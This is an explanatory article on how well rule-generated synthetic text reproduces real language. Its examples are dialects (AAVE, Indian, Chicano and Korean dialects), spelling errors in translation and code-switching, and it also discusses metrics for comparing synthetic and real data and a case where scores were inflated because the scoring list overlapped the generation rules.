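The speakers also objected to the word "acceptability" because it recalled a long history of people treating AAVE as incorrect English. The team instead asked whether the words and their order "make sense".

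Another objection concerned constructions with the word "ass", as in "I divorced his ass". These follow regular grammatical rules, but outsiders have often mistaken them for simple swearing, and the speakers found them sensitive. Ziems and colleagues left them out of the validation but kept them in the data. The rule that produces them changed 30% of the items in MNLI and 48% of those in RTE, both of which are GLUE tasks, so no speaker had checked one of the most frequent features in those two datasets.

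Early rounds of testing showed that the speakers' judgements differed mainly because they had different intuitions about what people could say in particular social settings, not because they used different grammars. The speakers helped to design a separate scale for rating how a sentence would be received in their community, from 1 ("not very cool") to 10 ("cool"). A hand-written rule doesn't take social setting into account, so it makes the same changes to a film review as to a question about someone's health.

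### From single rules to whole questions

Most rules did well on their own, but speakers were less satisfied when several were combined. Multi-VALUE tested this on CoQA, a collection of questions about short passages. Of 7,983 questions, the rules changed 1,726 for Chicano English (22%) and 6,825 for Indian English (85%). Speakers accepted 82.7% of the changed questions for Chicano English and 66.1% for Indian English.

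Ziems and colleagues attribute the lower Indian English figure to that dialect's larger number of features. Each extra change is another chance for error. If every change passed 95% of the time and failures were independent, a question with three changes would pass 86% of the time. It would take eight changes to bring the rate down to 66%, and CoQA questions are often only a few words long, so the rules probably also interfere with one another.

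In an example from the judges' instructions, "What was it called?" becomes "What-all have been it called?" One Multi-VALUE rule adds "-all" to question words, as in "Who-all came?", and another turns "We were there last year" into "We've been there last year". Judges approved each rule more than 99% of the time, but here "have been" seems to have replaced "was" without adjusting for "it", which requires "has" and should come between the two verbs.

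*EnDive* (2025), a test of language models in five dialects, used Multi-VALUE as a baseline and also found its output uneven. Multi-VALUE's share of successful translations varied with both the dataset and the dialect.

### Testing the rules against gold sets

A gold set is test data that real speakers have written or corrected. The speakers who judged the CoQA questions could rephrase or remove changes they found ungrammatical. Their corrected questions, together with those the rules had not changed, became gold sets for Chicano and Indian English.

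The team used these to compare models on synthetic and gold questions. The passages stayed in SAE, as they might if someone searched standard documents in their own dialect. The table shows RoBERTa's F1 scores, which measure, from 0 to 100, how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. RoBERTa is much weaker than current models, so the scores are useful here only for comparing the two kinds of data.

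| Training questions | Tested on SAE | Tested on gold Indian English | Tested on synthetic Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 81.8 | 77.7 | 76.1 |
| Synthetic Indian English | 81.1 | 80.5 | 80.3 |
| Synthetic mixture of dialects | 80.6 | 79.7 | 79.7 |

The model trained on SAE lost 4.1 points on the gold questions and 5.7 on the synthetic ones. The synthetic questions therefore correctly showed a loss but overstated it by about 40%. Training on synthetic Indian English recovered 2.8 of the 4.1 points, which helps anyone who needs a more robust model and has no dialect data.

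That benefit is weaker evidence that the synthetic data resembles Indian English. The mixture in the last row combines features from several dialects into one that nobody speaks, but it recovered about half of the loss. With BERT, another early language model, the mixture scored 75.0 on the gold questions and synthetic Indian English scored 75.1. Much of the improvement may come from training on varied grammar of any kind.

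The gold sets also depend on the rules. Speakers saw only questions that the rules had already changed, so they corrected mistakes in the features the rules covered. They had little reason to add features the rules had missed, and the bonus for a good rephrasing was only one cent. A model trained on the same rules would do well on such a test.

The model trained on SAE scored 81.6 on the gold Chicano English questions, almost the same as its 81.8 on SAE. Ziems and colleagues attribute the small gap to how few of the dialect's common features differ from SAE. But after corrections, only 1,498 questions, about a fifth of the set, contained any dialect features. No speaker checked whether they would have phrased the rest differently, so the gap may be small partly because the rules missed changes a speaker would have made.

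Speakers had more freedom in VALUE's gold sets, because they could replace a rewritten sentence with their own translation of the SAE original. They did so for about 5,300 of roughly 17,200 items. The other 69% are rule-generated sentences that the speakers confirmed.

### Is synthetic text a worst case?

Ziems and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems in both papers. They deliberately gave VALUE a high density of features, and they write that dialects are not deterministic, because speakers have some control over which features they use and adjust them to the setting. They also advise developers to test any product on real dialect data before releasing it. For Multi-VALUE, they argue that synthetic results are a lower bound, and that a model should do at least as well with real speakers because their speech has fewer dialect features.

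The Indian English results fit this argument, since the model scored higher on the gold questions than on the synthetic ones. The earlier VALUE results do not fit it. RoBERTa trained on SAE scored 0.2 to 0.7 points lower on gold AAVE than on synthetic AAVE in all six tasks for which the paper reports gold scores. These differences are small, and the different selection of items in the gold sets might explain them, but they don't suggest that the synthetic version was harder.

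Real text can contain things that the rules never produce, so a model's score on synthetic text is not a safe lower bound on its score on real text, even when the synthetic text is denser in dialect features. Multi-VALUE leaves out vocabulary because its designers could not describe it with general rules. In VALUE, replacing words made RoBERTa wrong on 5.9% of items that it had previously answered correctly, compared with 4.2% for leaving out auxiliary verbs. A model could therefore make more errors on real text with few dialect grammatical features but many unfamiliar words than on the synthetic text.

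Multi-VALUE's grammatical coverage is also hard to judge. Its rules include, on average, 87% of the features that the eWAVE atlas lists for each dialect, but this figure does not measure how much of people's usage the rules cover. eWAVE contains only features that linguists have met often enough to document, usually in one standard form. Some of the features that the rules omit, such as pronouns that differ according to whether "you" means two people or three, depend on facts that the text may not contain.

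The largest reported drop is also the most uncertain. The model trained on Standard American English (SAE) scored 68.8 on synthetic Colloquial Singapore English, 13 points below its score on SAE. Ziems and colleagues think much of this drop may come from a high density of just two features. That density depends on expert ratings, and the team made no gold set for Singapore, so we can't tell from these results how much of the drop would occur with real speakers there.

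## Do rule-made errors and mixed-language sentences match what people write?

Most sentences in the dialect gold sets came from rules, so they are little help in finding what the rules missed. Spelling errors and sentences that mix two languages allow a more direct comparison with synthetic data, because researchers have collected enough examples that people wrote themselves.

### Keyboard errors and human errors

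*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) tested systems that translated French, German and Czech talks into English. It added misspellings to the talks by rule, for example by swapping two adjacent letters or by replacing one letter in every word with its neighbour on the keyboard. It also used real misspellings, taken from Wikipedia's edit history for French, from Wikipedia and language learners for German, and from essays by non-native speakers for Czech.

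The table shows the BLEU scores of one of their models on French. BLEU rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and short phrases it shares with a human translator's version.

| Trained on | Tested on clean text | Tested on keyboard errors | Tested on human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 34.26 | 4.27 | 12.58 |
| Keyboard errors | 31.88 | 29.75 | 13.16 |
| Human errors | 26.94 | 5.30 | 27.49 |

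Training on keyboard errors raised the score on keyboard errors by 25 points but the score on human errors by only 0.6. A stronger model showed the same pattern, and its score on human errors fell slightly, from 17.42 to 16.86.

The 27.49 in the last row probably overstates how well training on human errors works. Belinkov and Bisk drew the training and test errors from the same list, which had an average of 2.7 misspellings for each French word it covered, so a model could learn many of the exact misspellings in the test. They found that test text with human errors had about as many words new to the model as clean text did, whereas every kind of synthetic error increased the number.

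### Errors of the ear and the finger

To find out why the synthetic errors helped so little, Belinkov and Bisk classified about 40 of the German human errors. They attributed 34% to the sounds of the language, such as "Tud" for "Tut", which a German speaker would pronounce the same way. Another 32% were omissions, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren". The rest included wrong verb endings, added letters and swapped letters. None of the synthetic rules left letters out or took account of sound.

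The sample is small, and the categories overlap. The missing "h" in "erfaren" is silent, so that error may also come from sound.

Typists also correct themselves, but a rule that inserts errors into finished text ignores this. *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (2025) describes a simulated typist that makes slips, notices some of them and fixes them. After it was fitted to Finnish typing data, its submitted sentences contained only 0.07% omissions and 0.11% substitutions, close to the human level. A writer who thinks "Tud" is the correct spelling, however, has no reason to fix it, so errors of sound may make up a larger share of the errors people publish than of the errors they type.

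### A wider mix of random errors

*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) reports a better result from rules that were in some ways cruder. The program left 60% of the words in the training text unchanged and applied one of four changes to each of the others, in equal shares: deleting a letter, inserting one, substituting one or swapping two. It chose letters at random, ignoring keyboard layout. The test used human errors from the same kinds of sources as before.

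| Source language | Clean text | Human errors | Human errors, after synthetic training | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 34.20 | 12.49 | 23.34 | 50% |
| French | 39.61 | 11.48 | 19.43 | 28% |
| Czech | 27.48 | 16.64 | 18.91 | 21% |

The two teams used different models and amounts of noise, so their scores are not directly comparable. But Karpukhin and colleagues also trained on each kind of error separately, and their results suggest that the teams disagree mainly because they used different kinds of error. For German, substitutions alone lowered the score on human errors by 0.50 points, much like the keyboard errors in the earlier study. Swaps alone raised it by 1.55, insertions by 2.51 and deletions by 4.90. Removing deletions from the full mix cut the gain from 10.85 points to 2.47.

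The wider mix covers more real errors because it can delete letters, as in "erfaren", as well as replace them. It is still a poor imitation of how people spell. Random substitution would turn "Tut" into "Tud" about once in 75 attempts, since it can replace any of the three letters with some 25 others. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions help because they shift the remaining letters, which makes the model rely less on exact positions. If so, these errors can be useful in training even though they are unrealistic.

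### Real misspellings at an unreal rate

The human errors in both studies are only partly real data, because people made the misspellings but a program placed them in the text. Belinkov and Bisk replaced every word for which they had a misspelling, which changed about 40% of the words in the French and German tests and half the words in the Czech test. If a word had several misspellings, the program picked one with equal probability, however common each one was.

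Real text contains far fewer errors. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, cite an estimate that 2.18% of the English words in a collection of Reddit posts are misspelled. Karpukhin and colleagues also tested lower error rates. When human errors affected 2.44% of the German words, training on synthetic errors raised the score by only 0.22 points, and it lowered the score on clean text by 0.67 points.

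Unsurprisingly, then, the same training made no significant difference on the Reddit posts themselves. The score rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French into English and fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English into French. Karpukhin and colleagues also point out that much of what is unusual about such posts isn't error, such as new words, emoticons, terms from other languages and deliberately shortened words. A French speaker who writes "catho" for "catholique" drops the last five letters, which a rule that deletes one letter at a time won't reproduce.

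Peters and Martins found further evidence for this explanation when they ran spelling correctors on the Reddit posts before translating them. Correction made the translations worse on average for all four systems they tested. Correction should have helped if the posts had been standard text with typing errors added.

Rules designed around such habits may do better. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) imitated several kinds of noise specific to social media and recovered part of the lost accuracy. Looking back at this and other work, Peters and Martins call it an open question whether training on synthetic errors helps with natural ones.

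### What has changed since

The question matters less for translation than it did, because larger models translate misspelled text much better. Peters and Martins estimated that if every word in an English text had two letters swapped, a conventional English–French system would lose about 71 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality, while GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, would lose about 4. The open models in their study were not specially trained for robustness.

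Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models in 2025 and found that typing errors lowered their scores, especially on mathematical reasoning. Keyboard-aware errors lowered scores less than naive ones did, perhaps because the models' training text contained similar errors. A test that uses naive errors may therefore overstate how much real typing errors lower scores.

Designers have also begun to fit their rules to recorded errors. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (2021) estimated the probability of each kind of error from collections of real errors. *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* (2025) repeatedly adjusted its synthetic errors until their distribution was close to that of errors in Hausa tweets. *KeySense* (2026), a system for typing with all ten fingers on a touchscreen, models where people's fingertips land around each letter and generates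 typing errors from that.

*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) bases both the types of error and their rate on the writing of English learners. The four types are spelling mistakes and wrong articles, prepositions and verbs. Learners typically make errors in 10–20% of words, so the tests use rates from 5% to 30%. Rates typical of learners would be far too high for Reddit, so whether errors are realistic depends on whose writing they are meant to imitate.

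### Where two languages can meet

Many bilingual people switch languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. It is common in conversation and on social media but rare in formal text, so researchers often generate examples. Many base their generation rules on the equivalence constraint, the linguist Shana Poplack's 1980 proposal that people switch only where the word order of the two languages matches.

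*Language Modeling for Code-Mixing* (Pratapa, Bhat and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with "She lives in a white house" and its Spanish translation, "Ella vive en una casa blanca". The constraint allows "Ella lives in una casa blanca". It rules out "Ella lives en una casa white" and "una white casa" because English puts the adjective before the noun and Spanish puts it after, so the two words have to be in the same language.

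To generate mixtures, the program takes a sentence and its translation and works out which words correspond. It then analyses the grammar of the English sentence, applies the same structure to the Spanish one, and finds every combination that satisfies the constraint. This example has five free choices: "She" or "Ella", "lives" or "vive", "in" or "en", "a" or "una", and "white house" or "casa blanca". That makes 2^5, or 32, sentences, of which 30 are mixed. The number doubles with each further choice. Pratapa and colleagues generated 31 million sentences from 100,000 pairs of tweets and their translations.

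### Three times too many switches

The generated mixed-language sentences switch languages much more often than people do. They switched at 35% of word boundaries, compared with 10.5% in real English–Spanish tweets.

The example shows why. If all 32 versions count equally, each of the five parts is as likely to be in English as in Spanish, whatever the language of the part before it. On average, the language therefore changes at two of the four boundaries between parts. The sentence has five word boundaries, so the average switch rate is 40%. A bilingual writer usually stays in one language for a while rather than choosing at random at every word.

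Pratapa and colleagues tested whether correcting the rate made the data more useful. They trained language models on single-language tweets and 5,000 real mixed tweets, with or without synthetic sentences, then measured the models' perplexity on other real mixed tweets. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. A perplexity of 1,000 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,000 equally likely words.

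| Synthetic sentences added | Perplexity overall | Perplexity at switches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1041 | 4824 |
| Permitted mixtures, chosen at random | 1019 | 4987 |
| Permitted mixtures, matched to the real switch rate | 986 | 4912 |
| Random fragments, matched to the real switch rate | 1060 | not reported |

Matching the switch rate more than doubled the improvement, from 22 points to 55. But when the researchers joined random stretches of English and Spanish at the correct rate and ignored the constraint, the model did worse than with no synthetic data (last row). The best mixture helped about as much as adding another 5,000 real tweets, but it could not replace real mixed tweets, since the perplexity without any was 1641.

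The synthetic data was meant to teach the model how people switch languages, but the last column shows that in this comparison it made the model slightly worse at predicting the word after a switch. The lowest perplexity at switches, 4386, came from randomly chosen mixtures in a different training order. Those mixtures switch too often, but that also gives the model more practice with switches.

Real text also has no single switching rate for synthetic data to match. An older set of English–Spanish tweets in the same study switched languages at only 6% of word boundaries, partly because most of its tweets used only one language.

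### Permitted and preferred

A generator could satisfy the constraint and match the switch rate but still switch languages where people seldom do. Sterner and Teufel (2025), in *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching*, tested whether bilinguals notice. They took real mixed sentences and moved the switch by translating a word next to it. One German–English tweet contains "I said maybe etwas leiser singen" ("maybe sing a bit more quietly"). The altered version has "maybe a little leiser singen". Both languages put "a little" before the word it modifies, so word order at the switch allows either version.

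Bilinguals saw pairs of sentences, one written by another bilingual and one altered, and chose the one they thought the bilingual had written. Across 11 language pairs, they were right between 75% and 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some altered sentences contained mistakes that gave them away. In a check of German–English sentence pairs, Sterner and Teufel judged 76% of those with genuine code-switching to be fair. If the judges had spotted every unfair pair and guessed the rest, they would have scored only about 62%, so they must also have recognised more natural places to switch languages.

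Three people judged each of 335 German–English pairs, and they did not always agree. All three chose the real sentence in 205 cases and the altered one in 22.

The equivalence constraint is also too strict in places. In *Code-Switching and Syntax* (2025), Sterner and Teufel note that researchers have found counterexamples to every model of code-switching, including this one. But grammar is still informative, as they showed by training a small model using only the grammatical structure of each sentence and the language of each word. It picked the real German–English sentence 79.4% of the time, the same as the bilinguals.

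This model learned tendencies from about 7,500 pairs of real and altered sentences, while the constraint only sorts switches into allowed and forbidden. A better generator would need to account for how likely a switch is in each context, as the variable rules for "is" and "are" do. Those likelihoods may not carry over between settings. Without further training, the model did worse on transcribed speech, scoring 62.8% for Turkish–German and 66.7% for Chinese–English.

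Giving the constraint to a language model does not reliably help either. In *Linguistics Theory Meets LLM*, Kuwanto, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) used it to choose words that a model had to include in a mixed sentence. Bilingual judges rated fluency from 1 to 3. For Llama 3.1, the average rose from 1.400 to 1.417 when the model started from English, but fell from 1.926 to 1.833 when it started from Hindi, Tamil or Malayalam. *Code-switching Speech Recognition Under the Lens* (2025) suggests that instructions based on the constraint may make the switching too rigid.

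### When natural sentences help

More natural data is not always more useful. Hamed, Vu and Habash (2025), in *The Impact of Code-switched Synthetic Data Quality is Task Dependent*, compared several ways of generating mixed Arabic–English sentences. Some replaced random Arabic words with English ones, some followed grammatical theories such as the equivalence constraint, and one used a translation model trained partly on real mixed sentences. Three people rated how natural samples from each method were.

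For machine translation, the methods that produced more natural sentences also produced better systems, with correlations of 0.92 without real mixed training data and 0.97 with it. For speech recognition, there was no significant correlation. Without real mixed data, the recogniser got 64.5% of words wrong in mixed sentences. Random word replacement reduced this to 61.7%, and random sentences that followed the equivalence constraint reduced it to 62.3%. Matching those sentences to the real switch rate gave 62.8%, so the adjustment that had helped Pratapa and colleagues did not help here.

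Replacing Arabic words with English dictionary entries to create synthetic text made translation worse but improved speech recognition. The dictionary entries can have the wrong meaning in context, so the translation system learned from sentences that no longer matched their translations. In speech recognition, the synthetic text only helped the system choose between possible transcriptions. With real mixed-language data included, the recogniser made fewer errors when its training text contained more of the words in the test (the correlation between missing words and errors was 0.84).

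Hamed and colleagues also suggest that naturalness matters less when a system still makes basic mistakes. In 100 sentences, they found code-switching problems in 70% of the recogniser's outputs but only 25% of the translations. Their study covers one language pair and at most eight methods, so the correlations are uncertain.

Developers still use the amount of mixing as a target. Yeo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Code-Switching ASR with Code-Mixing Guided Synthetic Speech*, used an index of mixing to guide synthetic Mandarin–English speech and found that this made the speech more useful for training recognisers. But the index measures how much the languages are mixed, not how natural the mixing is. *From Human Judgements to Predictive Models* (2024) found no clear relationship between such measures and people's ratings of mixed sentences.

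## How can the gap between synthetic and real data be measured?

An index of language mixing is a single number, so synthetic text can match real text on it while differing in other ways. Researchers have several tests for these differences. Many recent examples involve text from language models, but the calculations are the same for rule-generated text.

### Comparing feature rates

The simplest test is to count a feature in both sets of text and compare the densities:

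feature density = number of times the feature occurs / number of words

Some researchers divide the feature count by the number of sentences instead, and the choice can change the result. In *Language Variation in the Writing of African American Students*, Fitton, Johnson and colleagues (2021) counted AAVE features in stories by 207 pupils in grades 1 to 8. Older pupils used fewer features per word, but the rate per main clause did not differ significantly, probably because older pupils wrote longer clauses.

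Neither version divides by the number of places where the writer could have used the feature, so both depend on what people are writing about. The pupils' stories began "One day when I got home from school", which calls for the past tense. The most common feature was a past-tense verb without "-ed", at 1.07 per story, while a missing "is" or "are" before a noun, adjective or place averaged only 0.21. Synthetic stories in the present tense could have quite different densities even if they copied the pupils' habits exactly.

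Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, asked three language models to write tweets in AAVE and compared them with about 110,000 real tweets. A program found a missing "is" or "are" at nearly the same rate in human sentences (254.6 per 10,000) as in Llama 3's (254.3) and GPT-4o mini's (254.8).

The program itself is a possible source of error. In a check against hand-labelled interview sentences, it was right about 96% of the time. But the verb is missing in only a few per cent of sentences, so a program that never reported a missing verb would be right about as often.

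### Comparing rates by context

The match disappears when the missing verbs are sorted by subject. In the human tweets, people left out the verb 3% of the time after "he" and 3% of the time after "she", while Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini never did. After "me", both models left it out more often than people did. "Me" is rarely the subject of "is" or "are", so the program may have wrongly counted phrases such as "let me see" as missing a verb. If so, part of the matching total comes from counting errors.

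A more systematic test is to fit the same statistical model to both sets of text, as with a variable rule, and compare the effect of each context. Szmrecsanyi, Grafmiller and Rosseel (2019), in *Variation-Based Distance and Similarity Modeling*, developed a method of this kind for comparing national varieties of English. They looked at three choices, such as "the country's economic crisis" or "the economic crisis of the country". For each choice, they compared which contexts had a significant effect, how strong the effects were and how they ranked. The distance in strength is

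√[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …]

where a₁ and b₁ are the effects of the same context in varieties A and B. In one of their invented examples, five effects differ by 0.60, 0.30, 0.80, 0.11 and 0.08, which gives a distance of 1.05. They set the largest plausible distance for five effects at 4.47, so the similarity is 1 − 1.05/4.47, or 0.77.

Similarity scores between real varieties provide a baseline for judging synthetic data. Averaged over all three choices and all three measures, similarity was 0.69 among nine varieties and 0.80 among British, Irish, Canadian and New Zealand English. A synthetic version of a dialect should be closer to its original than these varieties are to one another.

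This test covers only the contexts that researchers have coded, and it needs enough examples of each. It compares how contexts affect the choice of a form but not how often the form is used overall, so synthetic text could pass while using a form twice as often as real speakers do. The models of Szmrecsanyi and colleagues also treat a context as having the same effect on everyone in a variety, so they would not detect people like Foxy Boston, whose rates for "is" and "are" changed by different amounts.

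### Comparing the spread between people

To check whether synthetic people differ from one another as much as real people do, researchers can compare standard deviations, which measure how far individuals typically fall from the average:

spread ratio = standard deviation of synthetic people / standard deviation of real people

A ratio below 1 means the synthetic people are too alike. For the ten invented speakers who left out between 0 and 19 verbs, the standard deviation is 7.5. The rule that gave everyone a 40% chance of leaving out each verb produces a standard deviation of 2.2, so the ratio is 0.29.

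Some of the variation in feature counts between real texts comes from their length. The pupils' stories contained 2.38 AAVE features on average, with a standard deviation of 3.31. Fifty-seven pupils used none and one used 22, but the stories also ranged from 12 to 753 words. If every pupil had used the features at the same rate per word, length and chance together would have produced a standard deviation of about 2.3. A generator with one rate for everyone could therefore look fairly accurate, with a standard deviation about 0.7 times the real one, despite modeling no differences between writers.

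If there are several samples from each person, researchers can separate lasting differences from chance by calculating

share of variation between people = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within each person)

*Speaker or Language?* (2026) reports this share for 41 acoustic features of spoken Luxembourgish and French. It ranged from 1% to 86%, with a median of 56%. A rule that gives everyone the same rate would produce a share close to zero.

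Synthetic data can have the same standard deviation as real data but a differently shaped distribution. For example, a smooth range of speakers and two separate clusters can have the same standard deviation. Even if the distributions match, each simulated person may answer differently from the real person they are meant to copy. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to over 500 questions and had it answer new questions as that person. The simulated people varied less than the real ones, and their answers correlated only weakly with those of their real counterparts (0.20 on average). Increasing the spread would not by itself raise that correlation.

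### Training a classifier to tell them apart

All these tests require someone to choose what to count. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe an alternative. They label equal numbers of real and synthetic examples, shuffle them, train a classifier on one part and test it on the rest:

accuracy = correct guesses / number of test examples

If synthetic and real data are the same, a classifier trained to tell them apart should have an accuracy of about 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n) for n test examples. With 400 test examples, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 53% could easily be chance. With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is 0.5 points, and 53% would be strong evidence of a difference.

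When a classifier is trained to tell synthetic data from real data, accuracy near 50% may only mean that the classifier was too simple or the test too small. High accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the classifier may have relied on something trivial, such as punctuation.

The result also depends on what counts as one example. Suppose a classifier is given single sentences from the ten invented speakers and their simulated counterparts. The verb is missing in 40% of the sentences in both groups, so the classifier cannot do better than chance. If it is given all 20 sentences from one speaker, it can label the speaker synthetic when 6 to 10 verbs are missing and real otherwise, and it will be right about 87% of the time.

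If each person has several records, they should all go into either the training set or the test set, or the classifier may succeed by recognising individuals. *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation* (2026), which applies this test to patient records, uses different patients for training and testing.

### Training on synthetic data and testing on real data

Someone who wants synthetic data for training may care less about whether it looks real than about whether it works. One way to find out is to train a model on synthetic data, train another on real data, and test both on real data:

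error ratio = error after synthetic training / error after real training

*Synthetic Electric Vehicle Charging Session Generation Using a Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (2026) uses this ratio to judge synthetic charging records. A ratio close to 1 means the synthetic data is about as useful as the real data. Anikina, Cegin and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison across 11 languages in *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages*. They found that the best text from language models came within 5% of real data in some settings.

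According to *Quantifying Quality of Class-Conditional Generative Models in Time-Series Domain* (2022), this test can detect synthetic data that covers only part of the real data, but not synthetic data that also includes examples no real person produces. That is how random spelling errors could improve translation even though most were unrealistic. The result also depends on the model being trained. *A review of Generative Adversarial Networks for Electronic Health Records* (2022) warns that a simple model may do equally well with synthetic and real data when a more complex one would not.

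Researchers sometimes reverse the test, training on real data and testing on synthetic data. In this version, a very high score can be a bad sign. *EPSVec* (2026) found that some synthetic texts were easier to classify than real ones, perhaps because they were too obvious. For example, a synthetic "positive review" may contain only praise, without the complaints a real one might include.

### Recovery in five Korean dialects

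An error ratio does not show how much either kind of data helped, because a capable model may do well with no extra training. Han therefore also tested the base model, before any dialect training, and calculated

recovery = (synthetic-trained score − base score) / (real-trained score − base score)

A recovery of 0% means the synthetic data did not help, and 100% means it helped as much as the real data. Alignment researchers have used the same calculation since 2023 to measure how well a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains.

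Han's test had 1,000 sentences, 200 from each of five regions, and three tasks: translating dialect into standard Korean, naming the region a sentence came from, and translating standard Korean into a given dialect. Han trained one copy of the base model, the open-weight language model Qwen3.8-27B, on 8,600 real examples and another on 26,600 synthetic ones. The chrF translation scores measure, from 0 to 100, how many short strings of characters the output shares with a human version.

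| Task and measure | Base | Synthetic-trained | Real-trained | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (chrF) | 50.69 | 69.45 | 80.14 | 63.7% |
| Naming the region (% correct) | 24.7 | 74.6 | 79.4 | 91.2% |
| Writing dialect (chrF) | 45.19 | 58.97 | 64.21 | 72.4% |
| Writing dialect (word list, amount of dialect) | 0.034 | 0.133 | 0.141 | 92.3% |
| Writing dialect (word list, right region) | 0.103 | 0.688 | 0.593 | 119.3% |

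For naming the region, the calculation is (74.6 − 24.7) / (79.4 − 24.7) = 49.9 / 54.7, or 91.2%.

That figure favors the synthetic data, because there was about three times as much of it. With 8,600 examples of each kind, recovery for naming the region was 71.3%, while comprehension hardly changed. Recovery also depends on the measure. If only exact matches with the human translation count, comprehension scores are 2.2%, 11.6% and 24.7%, and recovery falls from 63.7% to 42%.

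Han also found that making the synthetic text more like real speech did not necessarily make it more useful. Switching to conversational source sentences let the dialect rules apply about twice as often, which would count as a large improvement in a comparison of feature rates. But the switch changed the scores for comprehension, naming the region and writing dialect (chrF) by at most about half as much as repeating the training with a different random seed did.

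### Better than the real thing?

On the last measure in the table, the model trained on synthetic data beat the one trained on real data. This should be surprising, since the rules came from real speech.

The measure uses a list of words and endings typical of each region, and scores a sentence by how many it contains and whether they belong to the requested region. To test whether the list was independent of the synthetic data, Han removed every form that the rules could produce, which left nothing for any of the five regions. For example, all 12,790 forms on the list for Jeju, an island off the south coast, were among the 13,913 that the rules could produce.

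The synthetic-trained model had therefore learned to use the words that would raise its score. The real-trained model had learned from speech that also contained dialect words missing from the list, and using those did not raise its score. When Han compared the outputs with human translations instead, no model trained on synthetic data did better than the one trained on real data.

### Withholding a fifth of the words

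To test this explanation, Han divided the word list before generating any data. The rules could use 80% of the forms, and Han kept the other 20% for scoring only. The next table compares two models, each trained on 8,600 synthetic examples, one with the full set of rules and one with the restricted set.

| Recovery | Full rules | Restricted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of dialect (withheld forms) | 91.8% | 8.1% |
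| Right region (withheld forms) | 101.9% | 25.6% |
| Comprehension | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| Naming the region | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| Writing dialect (chrF) | 67.9% | 70.2% |

The model trained with the restricted rules hardly used the withheld words. It did slightly better on the three measures that do not depend on the list, but the gains were no larger than the differences between random seeds. A second restricted sample, with 8,758 examples, gave much the same result, with 8.4% recovery for the amount of dialect.

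The separation was not quite complete, because in 239 of the 8,600 restricted examples a word had an ending that could still earn points. But this would tend to raise the score on the withheld forms, so it is unlikely to explain the fall.

One conclusion is that training on rule-generated dialect did not teach the model to use dialect words outside the rules. Another is that a score based on those words is a poor measure of the model's other abilities. The chrF measure may also be too coarse to detect the loss. Much of a dialect sentence is ordinary Korean, so a model can match most of the characters in a human translation even if it misses many of the dialect words.

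### Metric-construction coverage

Han proposes a number for how far a scoring list overlaps with the rules, called metric-construction coverage:

metric-construction coverage = forms on the scoring list that the rules can produce / all forms on the scoring list

This value was 1 for the original list. To see what would happen at lower values, Han collected dialect forms from the test sentences, which had not been used to write the rules. Depending on the region, the rules could not produce 32.6% to 51.5% of these forms. This also directly measures the rules' coverage, which was only about half to two-thirds of the different forms people used. The rules would cover a larger share of running text, because the forms they covered were the more common ones.

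Han then made new scoring lists of 1,168 forms per region, with 200 lists at each level of coverage, and used them to rescore the same outputs from the model trained on 26,600 synthetic examples.

| Metric-construction coverage | Median recovery | Middle 95% of lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −54.8% | −191.4% to 9.5% |
| 0.25 | −0.9% | −70.4% to 40.9% |
| 0.50 | 32.8% | −7.9% to 63.9% |
| 0.75 | 58.6% | 30.2% to 79.6% |
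| 1 | 84.8% | 73.7% to 96.8% |

The model and its sentences were the same in every row, so the choice of list alone changed the recovery from −54.8% to 84.8%. A negative recovery means that the synthetic-trained model scored below the base model.

The exact figures near the top of the table are unreliable. With no overlap, the real-trained model led the base model by only about a third as much as it did with full overlap. Recovery is calculated by dividing by that lead, so small differences between lists change it a lot. The ranges for neighbouring rows overlap too much to tell the rows apart, but those for the first and last rows do not overlap.

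### How firm are the Korean results?

Han trained only one model on each restricted sample, and the two models in the comparison shared 66.2% of their source sentences. The sentences they didn't share could explain some of the difference between the models, but probably not a drop of more than 80 points that also appeared in the second sample.

No human judges rated the output. The chrF scores compare each sentence with a single human translation, so a model loses points for a different wording that speakers would find just as good. This could affect both models, and the scores don't show which one it affects more. The test sentences also came from the same collection as the real training data, which favours the model trained on real data.

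Recovery is an average over sentences, so it can hide a loss of variety. Han measured how much each model changed a standard sentence when translating it into each dialect. Human translators changed it a lot for some regions and less for others. The model trained on real data reproduced 76% of that spread, while the model trained on synthetic data reproduced only 31%.

### Leaked test data is a different problem

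A better-known cause of inflated scores is test questions appearing in the training data, which lets a model memorise the answers. The usual check is to search the training data for test sentences, but that would have missed the overlap here, which was between the list used to make the data and the list used to score it. Han compared the 26,600 synthetic examples with the whole source collection, looking for complete sentences of at least six words, and found no matches.

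To avoid this problem, researchers need to withhold some forms before they write the rules, or take their scoring list from another source, such as the published dialect dictionary Han suggests. Removing duplicate sentences would not have solved it. Multi-VALUE's gold sets have a milder version of the problem because they started from the rules' output.

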